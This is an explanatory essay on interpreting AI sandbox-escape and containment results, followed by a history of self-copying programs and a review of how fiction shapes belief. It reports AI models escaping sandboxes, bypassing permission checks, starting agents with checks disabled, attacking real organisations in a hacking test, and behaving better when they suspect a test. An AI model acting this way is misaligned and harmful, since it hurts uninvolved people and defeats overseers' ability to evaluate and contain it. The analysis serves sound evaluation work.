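# How Fiction and News Coverage Shape the Reading of AI Capability and Containment Claims

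## What a claim about AI capability or containment says

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems and publish much of what they find. Most of the results concern ordinary skills such as programming or mathematics. Some concern events that novelists and filmmakers described long before any machine could bring them about, such as a program copying itself to another computer, getting out of the environment its makers built for it, or proving so capable that its makers decline to release it. People already know stories like these when they learn of such a result, often from a headline. Some believe the report because it resembles a story, and others dismiss it for the same reason. Neither group has considered the test itself, so this section begins with what a laboratory measures and how it words the result.

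### Models, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. They are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has copied the model. A company can release the same weights as more than one product. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic announced two products that share one model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

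A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it take a series of actions in pursuit of a task, such as running commands, opening files and browsing the web. Because an agent's commands have effects, testers run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Containment is the broader term for technical limits, such as a closed network connection or a permission check, that are meant to keep a model's actions inside a chosen environment.

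An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers gather the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to honesty. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, some on the configuration with stronger safeguards and some on the configuration with looser safeguards.

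Such a card contains different kinds of claims. A capability claim is that a model can do something under some conditions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's benchmarks. That result shows skill at finding flaws, but not whether the model would look for them unasked. A propensity claim is about how often a model does something when it has the chance. During use inside the company, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A containment claim is about the model's surroundings and whether their limits held. For instance, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox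 to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

None of these settles the others. A capable model may rarely use its skill, and a sandbox can fail without any skill on the model's part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into the real computer systems of outside organisations during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and the models could reach the internet. They did not have to defeat a barrier to do so, unlike the OpenAI models that used an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. What the Claude models did online is still evidence about their capabilities and propensities, but the containment had failed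 before they did anything. Readers have good reason to distrust the word "escape" because it can describe both cases equally well.

### Six questions

A report of this kind has a fairly definite meaning once the reader can answer these:

1. What did the testers tell the model to do?
2. What access did the model have?
3. Which safeguards were off?
4. How often did the result occur, and in how many trials?
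5. What happened outside the test?
6. Who checked the result?

Nearly all of these questions have answers for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model was deliberately given internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one evaluation it attempted a supply-chain attack on people unconnected to the task, which means it tried to compromise software or services they trusted. AISI disclosed the incident in August, and in October AISI and Anthropic published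 investigations of the model's behaviour.

"The AI broke out" would be a poor summary of the incident because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that this was meant to mirror the tools an attacker would have. "It was only a test" would be just as poor, since real people were on the receiving end. In response, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations until it had tightened internet access and set up real-time monitoring of runs.

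What a model was instructed to do matters most when it has done something dramatic. In April 2026 Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that got out of a sandbox after a simulated user told it to try. Because of that instruction, the escape mainly demonstrated ability. If a model told to tidy a spreadsheet had done the same thing, it would be much stranger, and the developer would learn something about the model's propensities.

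### What 3.1% measures

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials (such as passwords and keys) or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 39% for Mythos 5, as Pogorelec reported. The result sounds alarming or reassuring depending on which number comes first.

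This is a propensity claim. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, summarised it as a "lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests". Measuring a tendency is only useful if nobody told the model to escape, so the model was presumably given another task that it could complete by using outside files or passwords. The same model could escape at very different rates depending on whether the prompt forbids it to leave its folder or demands success at any cost.

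The important words about access are "deliberately weakened". If a sandbox has no openings, every model scores zero, including a model that would take any opening it found. Testers therefore leave openings and count how often a model uses them. The weakening also partly answers the question about safeguards, because testers have deliberately removed a protection that ought to be there. Other protections may also be missing. For example, in the agent tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic left off the additional safeguards it applies in production.

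A percentage is also less reliable when it comes from few trials. One scenario in 32 and 31 in 1,000 both give 3.1%, but the first could easily be luck. Sample size matters less for the comparison with Mythos 5. Even with only 50 scenarios per model, 39% would be about 20 cases against one or two, a gap that chance would be unlikely to produce. For the comparison with Opus 5.5, Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3% at the usual 95% level, if the scenarios count as independent trials. The phrase "less sandbox-breaking behavior" in Pogorelec's headline is therefore right for the comparison with Mythos 5, two versions earlier, but there is no meaningful improvement over Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

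The percentage also doesn't measure consequences. Reading a stray file and logging in with another person's password both count as cases.

The best-documented outside evaluation of Mythos 5.2 is by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it assessed how far the model could automate AI research. The statement "METR evaluated Mythos 5.2" therefore doesn't mean that METR checked the sandbox figures. METR was not paid, and it relied on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. AISI also tested the model, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary on the system card, lists that work separately from the part on sandbox escapes.

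### Why it is not a rate of escape in ordinary use

The tempting misreading is that about one Mythos agent in 32 gets loose. A rough formula shows the mistake:

P(crossing) = P(opening) × P(crossing, given an opening)

In a weakened sandbox, the first factor, the chance that a task offers an opening, is close to 1 because the testers put the opening there. The 3.1% is an estimate of the second factor, the chance that the model crosses when it has an opening. In ordinary use the first factor is smaller and depends on how well each customer has set up its systems. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a thousand offers an opening like those in the test. The model would then cross in about 3 of every 100,000 tasks. Reading the 3.1% as the rate of escape in ordinary use would overstate that rate a thousandfold, but ten million tasks would still produce about 300 crossings, so the result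 matters even though it came from a controlled test.

One weakness of the formula is that it treats openings as a property of the environment alone, but a model that is good at finding software flaws can find openings that nobody left on purpose. Mythos 5.1 did something like this when it exploited the flaw in its testing partner's sandbox. If a model is a strong enough hacker, the first factor also depends on its capability, and a low propensity figure from a test with ready-made openings does not capture that.

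Mythos 5's reported rates depend on the test. The model went outside Anthropic's weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in AISI's exercise. The tasks and the behaviours counted were different, so neither number is the model's "real" rate. The figure of under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 comes from work inside Anthropic, which is closer to everyday conditions, but it covers a different set of behaviours in a different model and includes only what the monitoring caught.

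### When the model treats the situation as a test

All this assumes that a model acts in a test as it would elsewhere. There is particular reason to doubt this for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic found signs of test awareness in its internal activity more often than in other recent Claude models. Anthropic scored readings of that activity from a set of automated audits on a scale of 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36%. In that post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

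*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment on how much models' behaviour changes when they are told they are in a test. Researchers gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1 the line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The post describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days, the chart covers a single environment, and the added line was chosen because it had been the most telling in earlier work. Nobody has shown that the sandbox scenarios set off the same response, but if all of them did, the 3.1% would correspond to something like 15% in runs where nothing hinted at a test.

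Conversely, a model that thinks its surroundings are a game may behave worse in a test than it would among people it treats as real. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

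So 3.1% could be too high or too low, by an unknown amount. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of the company's case that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

### From the test to the reader

Framing is the choice of which facts to present and which words to use, which makes some interpretations come more easily than others. For example, "down from 39%" and "still one scenario in 32" both describe Mythos 5.2 accurately. Anthropomorphic language gives a machine human traits, as when Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentioned the earlier models' history of "going rogue in testing".

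A claim usually starts as a log of what an agent did, which can run to thousands of lines. The laboratory summarises many such logs in a paragraph or a percentage. A journalist turns the laboratory's text into an article, somebody writes a headline for it, and many readers read only the headline. The misconfigured hacking tests went through these steps in about a day. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the first three of the four cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, writing that a model had "reached the internet" and then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The headline on Muncaster's (2026) article the next morning, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, gave the right number of victims but replaced "reached" with "escaped", and the summary line said the models "broke free of sandbox".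 Neither line mentioned that the testers had told the models they had no internet access, or that a configuration error had given it to them.

The coverage of Mythos 5.2 left out less of the original claim. Kovacs's headline reads "Fewer Sandbox Escapes", and the summary beneath it includes the condition that the testing was controlled. Someone scrolling past sees only the headline and has to fill in the sandbox, the instructions and the meaning of "escape" from memory, which for many people includes a good deal of fiction.

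## Self-copying programs in fiction and in computing

One story that readers know before they see such a headline is about a program that copies itself from computer to computer until nobody can get rid of it. Writers and engineers developed that story together from the late 1940s on, and each group took ideas and words from the other. People tend to picture the program as a single thing, but it has five separate parts:

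1. Self-copying: it makes working copies of itself on other machines.
2. Intelligence: it can work out what to do when its author's instructions run out.
3. A wish to survive: it acts in order to go on existing.
4. Concealment: it hides from the people who run the machines.
5. Being impossible to stop: nothing short of destroying the network removes it.

The real programs in this history all copied themselves, and one also hid. None was intelligent or wanted to survive, and none proved impossible to stop.

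### A theory, a short story and a demonstration

The mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could copy itself before there were any networks for it to spread through. Such a machine needs a complete description of itself to work from, but that description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), was to use one tape twice. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and makes a new machine, and a copying unit duplicates the tape for the new machine without interpreting it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann hoped that such machines would evolve by passing on random changes until some could solve hard scientific problems. His one detailed design needed about 200,000 cells on a grid, and nobody ran it, even in simplified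 form, until 1995.

In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli began experimenting with a much simpler self-copying system on the computer of von Neumann's group. It was a row of squares, some of which held a number. Under the simplest rule, which he had first tried by hand on graph paper, a 3 put a copy of itself three squares away at each step. Self-copying therefore doesn't require intelligence.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, came to the idea through programming. In the late 1960s he worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, where faulty code sometimes spread by accident when researchers sent each other programs. As Benford recalls in *The Scarred Man Returns*, he wrote a few lines of Fortran that attached themselves to programs on their way to a certain terminal. By the next day they had spread to a lot of unrelated code, and he sent a message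 telling people which lines to look for. In that 1999 account, he started on the laboratory's own communications system and later repeated the experiment on the ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. In *Catch Me If You Can*, a later column in *Communications of the ACM*, he places the first attempt on the ARPANET. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm* confirms that Livermore had its own network from 1964, but the account of the experiment itself depends on Benford's memory.

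Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man" appeared in the magazine *Venture* in May 1970. Two employees of a computer company write a program that dials random seven-digit telephone numbers, hangs up if a person answers, and copies itself if a computer of the same type answers. It steals a few seconds of computing time at random moments, so that programmers blame the hardware, and the two men then sell the cure. One of them calculates that the program will reach half the company's computers in North America in five months. This estimate is reasonable if there are about 8,400 compatible computers. With a call every twenty minutes and ten million possible numbers, the number of affected machines would double every eleven or twelve days.

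Benford called the program VIRUS and the cure VACCINE. David Gerrold used the same two names in his novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972). In *The Internet Worm Incident*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford wrote that Gerrold's was the first published use of "virus" he knew of. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, pointed dictionary-makers to Benford's earlier story. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) counts at least five such stories from the decade.

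Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at Bolt Beranek and Newman to demonstrate software that let a running program move to a less busy computer. It printed "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of just moving, then wrote Reaper to find and end the copies. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, he says that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, that it caused no problems, and that the operators had given permission for the software it travelled on. He objects to the word "infected" and compares Creeper to an allergy test rather than a cold. He wrote Reaper for the satisfaction of having done it. Benford's column gives a more dramatic account, in which Creeper infected the network and users hurried to write Reaper in response.

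John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) added the idea that such a program could be impossible to stop. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is a fugitive from a secret government school who can reprogram a continental computer network from a telephone. He releases a "tapeworm" that makes the government's secrets public, and the authorities cannot remove it without dismantling the network. According to the science fiction news site File 770, Benford has said that Brunner heard the idea from him in 1969. A reader of the site replied that Brunner only had to pay attention, since email, computer bulletin boards and telephone hackers all existed before the novel came out. Brunner may have drawn on both Benford and the technology of the time.

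### The worms at Xerox PARC

In the late 1970s, Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. At night, many of them only tested their own memory. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe using these machines as one large computer, with programs that spread to idle Altos in the evening and retreated in the morning. They had earlier compared the idea to the film *The Blob*, and one researcher spoke of "vampire programs". The name "worm" came from Brunner's novel after the experiments had begun, when S. Weyer pointed out the resemblance. Shoch and Hupp took two epigraphs from the novel and wrote that an omnipotent tapeworm was "quite beyond our current capabilities".

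A PARC worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. To add a segment, an existing one queried one address after another until a machine replied that it was idle. It then sent that machine a request to restart over the network and a copy of the worm to load. It could not take a machine from a program that was already running. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for writing to a local disk, so that users could trust the worms not to alter their files. The segments sent each other regular status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and found a replacement.

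One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to exercise this mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of machines apparently crashed. When somebody restarted the memory test on one, the worm loaded itself within moments and crashed the machine again. They could only guess that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. The surviving copies kept looking for new machines, and every machine they reached crashed. The building was large, nobody could tell which computers were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp wrote that they began to imagine a scene from Brunner's novel, with workers running around the building after a worm that keeps moving somewhere else.

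Shoch and Hupp had worried about such an accident and had built in an emergency stop, which has no counterpart in the novel. They used a separate control program to send a packet through the network that stopped every worm, whatever else it was doing. About 100 dead machines remained around the building and had to be restarted by hand.

They later found more ordinary ways for a worm to grow out of control. If a worm had two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnected the middle, each segment would lose contact with the other and find a new partner, leaving two complete worms when the cable was reconnected. Better error checking and a "worm watcher", a program that shut down any worm that grew past a set limit, solved much of this problem. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. The worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens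 around the building, made wake-up calls to users' telephones, divided up the work of drawing animations, and tested network connections on as many as 120 machines.

### The Morris worm and its press

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began breaking into computers on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 machines. By Spafford's definition it was a worm, because it ran independently and sent full working copies of itself to other machines, whereas a virus adds itself to other programs. It got in through flaws in common mail and user-lookup software, guessed passwords, and settings that let trusted machines log in without a password. Once in, it ran a 99-line program that fetched the rest of the worm.

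Each copy of the worm was supposed to check for others on the same machine, and one of any pair would then quit. But the copy due to quit first spent some time guessing passwords, and one copy in seven skipped the check altogether. Copies accumulated until the machines could do nothing else. Spafford found no code meant to cause damage or to stop the worm from spreading.

Journalists had already linked computer viruses to science fiction before the worm appeared. In January, McLellan's *Computer Systems Under Siege* (1988) had introduced the viruses then spreading on personal computers as a possible "science-fiction nightmare come to life", and the headline of Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* played on a film title. The Los Angeles Times (1988) now described the worm as a "diabolical program" on an "unprecedented rampage", and in another of its reports a manager at the National Science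 Foundation called it "a mean-spirited, vicious thing". The New York Times' *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security* described it as replicating "madly out of control", and the next day Markoff (1988) wrote in *How a Need for Challenge Seduced Computer Expert* that it "sped madly out of control".

Engineers used the same comparisons. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, by Eichin and Rochlis, describes how a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the worm apart in one night. At 4:22 on Friday morning, as the group watched it attack another machine in a new way, Rochlis said it felt like the film *Aliens* and asked where Sigourney Weaver was. By then the group was running the worm on a small isolated network, but watching it was still frightening. Reporters wanted pictures and were disappointed that the worm did nothing visible. Several also seemed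 sorry that World War III wasn't moments away, although Eichin and Rochlis thought that most of the press asked honest questions.

Some of the reporting errors had nothing to do with fiction. MIT staff had told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own were infected, which was a pure guess. Careful reporters explained how these numbers could be extrapolated to 6,000 machines, but others stated as fact that at least 6,000 had been hit. Spafford estimated that under 5% of the internet's computers were infected, or fewer than 3,000. Markoff wrote that each copy reported its location to a computer in Berkeley every second, and that this was how Morris discovered the mistake. According to Spafford's analysis, the worm tried to send a message about once every 15 infections, and a bug prevented it from ever sending one.

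Within days, Morris's mother told reporters that *The Shockwave Rider* was one of the most tattered books in her son's room. The Los Angeles Times telephoned Brunner for *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, and he said he didn't think the book would have given Morris an education. The evidence that the novel influenced Morris is thin. A worn copy shows that he liked the book as a teenager, but the break-in methods came from a close knowledge of the Unix operating system, and programmers had been writing worms for years.

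### How the program acquired a mind

Benford's VIRUS and Brunner's tapeworm are tools that people write for their own reasons, greed in one case and politics in the other. Other writers gave the machine its own motives. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, an American defence computer takes control of the nuclear missiles and uses them to punish disobedience. It has intelligence and a will but does not spread, and it cannot be stopped because its makers sealed it inside a mountain. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) combined a program that spreads with a machine that has a will. A student's program spreads through other people's computers, becomes conscious, and takes over more of them to survive and to find the student. Shoch and Hupp recommended the novel to their readers.

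The *Terminator* films built up the same combination in stages. A year after *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game, *The Terminator* introduced Skynet, a defence network that decides all people are a threat. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet also acts to preserve itself, starting a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. In the third film (2003), Skynet is software on ordinary computers all over the world, with no central machine to destroy. The *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025 feature an AI called the Entity, which starts as a cyberweapon, escapes its makers' control, falsifies what people see on their screens and looks for a bunker in which to outlast a nuclear war.

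Writers sometimes attribute minds and motives to real programs as well. Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. In a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Benford called it "a smart virus with a grudge" and "self-aware". The same column describes much of its code as unremarkable.

### The five parts in real programs

The table compares four of the fictional machines with the real programs.

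| Program | Copies itself | Intelligent | Wishes to survive | Hides | Impossible to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIRUS in "The Scarred Man" (1970) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tapeworm in *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Colossus (1966) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Skynet in the third *Terminator* film (2003) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creeper, Tomlinson's version (early 1970s) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
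| PARC worms (late 1970s) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Morris worm (1988) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The Morris worm matches Benford's VIRUS in every column. A report can therefore resemble fiction and still be accurate, if the fiction is as modest as Benford's 1970 story. The resemblance misleads readers who learn that a program copied itself and assume it has Skynet's other traits. It is also a mistake to dismiss a program because it lacks those traits, since self-copying and a bug were enough to bring down 100 computers at PARC.

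Spafford's account shows how little intelligence the Morris worm had. It guessed passwords in a fixed sequence: the account name, the same name backwards, a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's own dictionary. Its attack on the user-lookup software worked on one make of computer but only crashed the software on the other. A programmer could have written the missing code in a few hours, but the worm kept using the code it had. At the University of Pennsylvania, where no machine was vulnerable, it tried to break in 210 times in twelve hours. An AI agent might notice that the attack was failing and write the missing code itself, which is one reason laboratories now test whether models can copy themselves.

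The behavior of these programs is not evidence of a wish to survive. Shoch and Hupp called their simplest program the Existential worm and joked that its only purpose was to stay alive. It replaced lost segments as instructed, but it also followed a timer that ended each segment after a random interval, which they had added to test the replacement mechanism more often. The runaway worm kept loading itself into machines that crashed at once, which used up the machines it needed, so a program that wanted to survive would have had reason to stop. One in seven copies of the Morris worm became what Spafford called "immortal" because of a random number. Brunner told the *Los Angeles Times* much the same about computers in general, saying that they stick with what they were told to do.

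The Morris worm did conceal itself. It disguised its entry in the list of running programs, encrypted its files in memory and deleted them from the disk, and regularly replaced itself with a fresh copy so that no process ran suspiciously long. Morris had written all of this in advance, and it did not work for long. Administrators at Berkeley noticed the worm shortly after it arrived because their machine was unusually busy.

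Whether anyone can stop such a program depends a good deal on who runs the network. At PARC, one organisation owned every machine, and its researchers had prepared a stop command. The internet of 1988 had many owners and the worm had no stop command, so people had to find its weaknesses and tell each other about them. They found weaknesses quickly. A group at Berkeley published interim defences less than twelve hours after the worm was discovered, and by Thursday evening researchers at Purdue University had confirmed that an empty folder named "sh", in the right place, was enough to keep it out. Telling each other was harder, because many sites had disconnected themselves for safety and the warnings travelled over the same network as the worm. A warning Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning reached the University of Maryland at nine that night. Most machines were back online by the following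 Tuesday, but a few forgotten copies were still trying to break into other computers in early December.

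## How stories change what people believe about technology

Most people who read that an AI model got out of its sandbox have no direct experience of sandboxes, but they have at least heard of Skynet. Psychologists have proposed several ways that fiction could change beliefs about the real world. A story could absorb people so fully that they stop raising objections, leave false facts in their memory, or make one kind of event easy to picture. Repeated exposure to similar stories could also change beliefs slowly over years. The founding studies dealt with a murder, general knowledge and lists of names rather than AI. Research on AI consists mostly of surveys, which make it hard to separate the effects of films from differences between the people who watch them and those who don't.

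### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, with the reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that it can change beliefs. Absorbed readers are less inclined to object, the events can feel like personal experience, and they come to care about the characters. Green and Brock measured absorption by having readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it".

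Students in the first three experiments read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Its author wrote it to explain how people die and offered no views on crime or psychiatry, but a reader could conclude that such attacks are common or that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. In the first experiment, with 97 students, Green and Brock compared the more absorbed half with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed students thought stabbings were more common, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on two questions with eight possible answers each. They also tended to favour stricter limits on psychiatric patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

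In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The less absorbed half drew 10.5 circles on average, and the more absorbed half drew 4.1. Absorption may have made readers less critical, or noticing false details may have kept readers from becoming absorbed.

To find out whether absorption changes beliefs or beliefs change absorption, Green and Brock had to vary how absorbed people were, which proved difficult. They asked some students to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old, but a number of them reported getting too caught up in the murder to keep looking. For the fourth experiment they chose a quieter story, in which a starving boy and his dog drift on an iceberg and neither harms the other. This time the word search lowered absorption from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105, and agreement with statements about loyalty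 and friendship also fell. On a seven-point scale, ordinary readers averaged 4.86, the word-searchers 4.65, and 135 students who had read an unrelated story or none 4.50. The story had therefore moved ordinary readers by about a third of a point, and the word search removed more than half of that effect. Part of the reason may be that the word-searchers took in less of the plot, since the difference in beliefs between them and ordinary readers was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for one of two measures of comprehension.

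In all four experiments, Green and Brock told some students that the story was fiction and others that it was fact, and this generally made no difference to their beliefs. In the first three, many students couldn't remember which they had been told. In the fourth, students had to confirm the label before reading, and nearly all of them remembered it, but fiction still affected them as much as fact. Knowing that *The Terminator* is fiction may therefore protect a viewer less than expected. However, both stories in the experiments were realistic, and a killer robot from the future may be easier to dismiss than a murder in a shopping mall.

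Psychologists have since revised the idea that an absorbed reader leaves the real world behind. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the research, reports that attention rises and falls with the suspense, and that more absorbed viewers also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers whose own experience contradicts the story may become critical and stop being absorbed. Someone who builds sandboxes for a living would presumably stop being absorbed in a film about an AI escaping sooner than other viewers would.

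### False facts and the passage of time

Readers also remember some of the claims that stories make about the world. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing true and false claims and then took a general knowledge test. People used both kinds of claims to answer the questions, and did so more after reading the stories repeatedly. They were aware of doing this, but reading the stories also made them more likely to believe they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answer was an error that people rarely made without reading the stories.

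Warning readers about errors in a story doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio told students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on those errors just as heavily as without a warning. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference either. The effect shrank only in a third experiment, and it did not disappear.

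It is less clear that fiction misinforms people more than other texts do. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* suggests that absorption may cut readers off from what they already know, so that they miss errors, but also that readers busy following a plot may not take in minor details at all. If the second point is right, a viewer of a *Terminator* film would forget the technical dialogue and remember what the plot depends on, such as a machine that fights back when people try to switch it off.

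Beliefs acquired from fiction can also grow stronger after reading. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter tested this in 2007, and Houghton (2023) reports that the effects they found persisted and even increased after two weeks. Psychologists call this delayed gain a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people at first discount what they read because it came from a story, but then forget the source sooner than the content. The one-week results of Marsh and colleagues suggest that the effect is not automatic, since the stories had most influence on questions that people had already answered in the first session. If people retain a fictional fact because they recall it, a news article that mentions Skynet may do more to preserve the idea than a film seen once years ago.

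### Availability and repeated viewing

People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called availability. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought there were more names from the famous group, because those names were easier to recall.

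Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that films affect discussions of AI because people who have watched a machine uprising can easily recall it. People who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the day Skynet starts its nuclear war, because they didn't believe the film. But when somebody proposes building a very intelligent machine, they ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened in another country. Yudkowsky's evidence comes from conversations, not an experiment. The error he describes goes a step beyond the one Tversky and Kahneman found, because their listeners had heard real names, while a fictional uprising should not be counted at all when judging how likely a real one is.

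Cultivation theory concerns the effects of years of television viewing rather than of a single story. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed in 1976 that people who watch a lot of television come to see the real world as resembling the world on the screen. Researchers test this mainly by comparing heavy viewers with light viewers, so most of the evidence is correlational. Television tends to show scientists as good and science as dangerous, and heavy viewing has been associated with both more reservations about science and more faith in its promise.

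Later researchers studied single genres, reasoning that someone who watches mostly science fiction gets a different picture of technology from someone who watches mostly sport. Science fiction's picture of AI is itself mixed. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* murders astronauts, but Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films are loyal and helpful. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, cite several works as evidence of this mix, including a 2022 study of AI in entertainment media by Nader and others. They add that menacing portrayals may outnumber friendly ones, but that earlier studies had not counted them systematically.

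### Whether a film is evidence

So far this has been about what stories do to people's beliefs. Whether people ought to change their beliefs because of a story is a separate question, and the main subject of Yudkowsky's essay. He writes no formula, but one can restate the argument with the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds after the film = odds before the film × P(film shows an escape | escape is feasible) / P(film shows an escape | escape is not feasible)

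Screenwriters pick events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anybody last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. That ending may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it would be dull to watch. The likelihood ratio here is the probability that a film shows an AI escaping if escape is feasible, divided by the probability that it shows one if escape is not feasible. If a screenwriter would include the escape either way, the ratio is 1, and the film should not change anyone's belief about whether escape is feasible.

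Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an AI model can escape containment. A film that was equally likely to be made whether or not escape is feasible has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance stays at 10%. A laboratory test can change the estimate because its result depends on what the model can do. If testers would report an escape with 60% probability when escape is feasible and 10% when it isn't, a reported escape has a ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 9 and the chance to 40%.

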